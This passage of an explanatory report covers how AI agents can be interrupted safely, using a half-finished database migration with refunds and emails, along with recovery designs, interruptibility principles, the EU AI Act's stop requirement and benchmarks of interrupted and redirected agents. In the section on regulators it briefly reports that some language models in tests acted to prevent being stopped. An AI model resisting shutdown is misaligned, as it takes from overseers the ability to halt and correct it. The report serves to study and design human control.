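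*Cordon* (2026) describes a system that makes reversible changes in a separate copy and applies them only after checking the whole task. In the migration, other programs would keep using the old database while the agent copied all 1,000 records, then switch to the new one in a single step. Stopping the agent after 600 records would leave 600 unused copies. The designer would still have to carry over any updates customers made during the copying.

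| Method | Records after the stop | Is every stopping point harmless? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing in place | 600 new, 400 old, and perhaps one duplicated or missing | No |
| Batches of 250 | 500 new, 500 old | Only if every program can read both databases |
| One batch of 1,000 | All in the old database | Yes |
| Checkpoints with compensating actions | 600 new, 400 old | No, but a recovery procedure can repair each one |
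| Separate copy with a final switch | All in the old database, plus 600 unused copies | Yes |

The recovery procedure should not depend on the model's judgement. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for asking a language model to find the compensating operation and its inputs, because the model may invent them.

A checkpoint also has to include more than the data for the agent to resume. *SecondChance* (2026), a test of how agents recover from their own errors, saves both the state of the environment and the history the agent could see. Before the agent continues, the test checks the restored state against recorded tool outputs, database values and *hashes* (short codes that change if the data does).

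### Refunds and emails

Suppose the agent also sends each customer a $5 refund and an email when it moves their record. After the stop, 600 customers have the money and the message, and none of the five methods can undo that. The company could ask for the money back, but it would need the customers or their banks to cooperate.

*Atomix* (2026) uses a travel booking to show that some actions are easier to reverse than others. The agent can release a flight hold for a full refund and cancel a hotel reservation for a fee, but it cannot recall the confirmation email. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that designers classify actions in a similar way beforehand, and let an agent take an action that nobody can compensate only if a policy explicitly authorises it.

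Designers can also delay such actions. Cordon holds outgoing messages and payments in an *outbox* until the task has passed its checks. If each record takes five seconds, the migration lasts 83 minutes. Without an outbox, a stop at almost any point in that time leaves some customers with a refund and others without. If an outbox sends ten refunds a second at the end, only a stop during the last 100 seconds has this effect.

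A stop can also leave it unclear whether a payment went through. If the harness shuts down after sending refund 601 but before logging it, an agent that resumes from the log will send the refund again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, lists duplicated irreversible actions among the failures that can follow a restart. One remedy is to give every payment a fixed identifier, so that the payment service recognises a repeated request and ignores it. A local transaction or a log of past steps is not enough to guarantee outside effects such as payments. *Agent libOS* (2026) reviews several systems with such guarantees and finds that they all either rely on explicit mechanisms like these identifiers or exclude outside calls from the proof.

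Few designs offer any way to undo an agent's work. Of the 435 works that *Always-On Agents* examines, only 27 include a rollback mechanism.

### What regulators and developers ask for

The second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, which Singapore organised in May 2026, produced a consensus with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. One of its ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents is interruptibility, which means that people should be able to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent should be unable to tamper with the controls. Developers should therefore put the controls outside the model's reasoning, where they work even if that reasoning favours continuing. This is important because, in tests, some language models have acted to prevent being stopped. Whoever controls the environment in which the agent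 runs is responsible for reversing the effects of the agent's actions when necessary.

An agent that sends payments or emails cannot meet the principle, taken literally, because nobody can reliably reverse them. A designer can come close by requiring a person's approval for each irreversible action, but people who see too many requests may start to approve them without reading them.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is legally binding but covers only systems the Act classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. An agent that only moves a shop's customer records would probably not count. The person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to intervene or to press a stop button that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". A button that only ends the harness's loop would not always leave the system in such a state. The Act does not specify what a safe state is for a half-finished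 database migration, so the provider would have to define something like the set $A$.

Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published as a draft in September 2026, forbids the company's models to resist shutdown or hide their reasoning (Bishop, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, 2026). The draft is meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) adds that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules, and that Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training.

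Under these rules, an agent that stops after 600 records when told to has behaved correctly, even though the job is unfinished. But an agent can obey immediately and still leave record 601 duplicated. The people who design the tools and the database are responsible for preventing that.

### How often people interrupt coding agents

Baumann and colleagues collected almost 18,000 sessions from software developers who agreed to share their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, where a turn is one prompt and the agent's work in response. In 45.7% of turns, they let the agent finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns.

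The dataset contains about 13 prompts per session. If the same interruption rate applies to the other agents in the dataset, there was more than one interruption for every two sessions. Many turns are too short to interrupt, since half last no more than about 20 seconds. One in a thousand lasts 55 minutes or more, and stopping the agent during one of these can leave much more work unfinished.

People seem to supervise agents differently as they gain experience. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of an Anthropic study, reports that new users of Claude Code interrupt it in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports from the same study that new users let the agent act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users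 give it more freedom. Experienced users may be approving fewer individual actions and interrupting when something looks wrong. If so, more of their interruptions will come partway through a chain of actions, where a safe stopping point matters most.

Developers' accounts fit this pattern. In the survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed, mainly because it has strayed from the task's intent, scope or direction.

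All these figures come from programming, where version-control software keeps earlier copies of files and makes many mistakes easy to undo. They may not apply to agents that handle payments or customer data.

### Continuing after an interruption

Most tests of interrupted agents measure whether the agent finishes its task, and few check what state the interruption leaves the agent in. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* finds this gap in tests of spoken assistants, which mostly check whether the assistant stops talking at the right moment. *IHBench* (2026) is an exception. In one example, a user interrupts an explanation of an insurance claim to correct an address, and the assistant has to record the correction and resume at the right step without repeating what the user has already heard.

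In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested redirection on 165 web tasks, such as shopping and finding routes. They gave each agent an incomplete or incorrect request, then sent the missing information or correction partway through. By default, they sent it once the agent had taken 60% as many actions as it had in an earlier run. When the message added a requirement, the success rate within 30 further actions ranged from about 23% for Mistral-Large-3 to 55% for Claude Opus 4.5. Most successes came within the first ten actions after the message.

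An agent can keep using outdated information after the user changes the task. In one failed run, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user gave a different starting point. The agent acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the map's form, so it reported times for the wrong journey. In a successful run, the agent changed the form and recalculated the route before answering.

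These success rates don't measure how much harm the interruption itself did, because the uninterrupted agents in the comparison never received the missing information and no agent received the complete request from the start. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Chang, Ma and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of an interruption more carefully in *Switch-SWE*. They gave seven coding agents 200 programming tasks under two conditions. In one, the agent received all the requests for a task in order. In the other, requests from four other unfinished tasks came between them. Each task had its own copy of the files, so work on one could not overwrite another.

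The agents solved 11.5 percentage points fewer tasks on average when they had to switch between tasks. The drop ranged from 6 points for GLM-5.3 to 15 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and Claude Opus 5 fell from 53.5% to 41.5%. Since the files were intact, the drop probably came from how the agents used the record of the conversation. Some confused the requirements of different tasks or lost track of what they had finished. One planned to collect changes from several tasks when it should have submitted the changes from only one.

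The drop was 14.9 points when the other tasks involved a different part of the software and 8.1 points when they involved the same part. Chang and colleagues suggest that work on the same part may give the agent more context it can reuse, but the two groups contained different main tasks, so the cause is uncertain.

They then built an add-on that shows the model only the parts of the record relevant to the current task. A fuller version also keeps a short summary of each task's requirements, progress and remaining work. The table gives the share of tasks that each of two models solved.

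| | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Without switching | 46.5% | 49.0% |
| With switching | 31.5% | 43.0% |
| With switching and relevant history only | 42.5% | 46.5% |
| With switching, relevant history and summaries | 47.0% | 48.5% |

The fuller version almost eliminated the loss for both models. The add-on removes only information that belongs to other tasks and keeps what the agent needs, unlike a full reset of the drone's memory.

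Structured notes can also help a different agent take over. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) tests this on 739 synthetic tasks in which one agent continues another's unfinished work. Most of the six models continued the work better when they received a structured description of the task's state. An operator who stops one agent and assigns the remaining 400 records to another would need to pass on such a description, including which refunds have already gone out.
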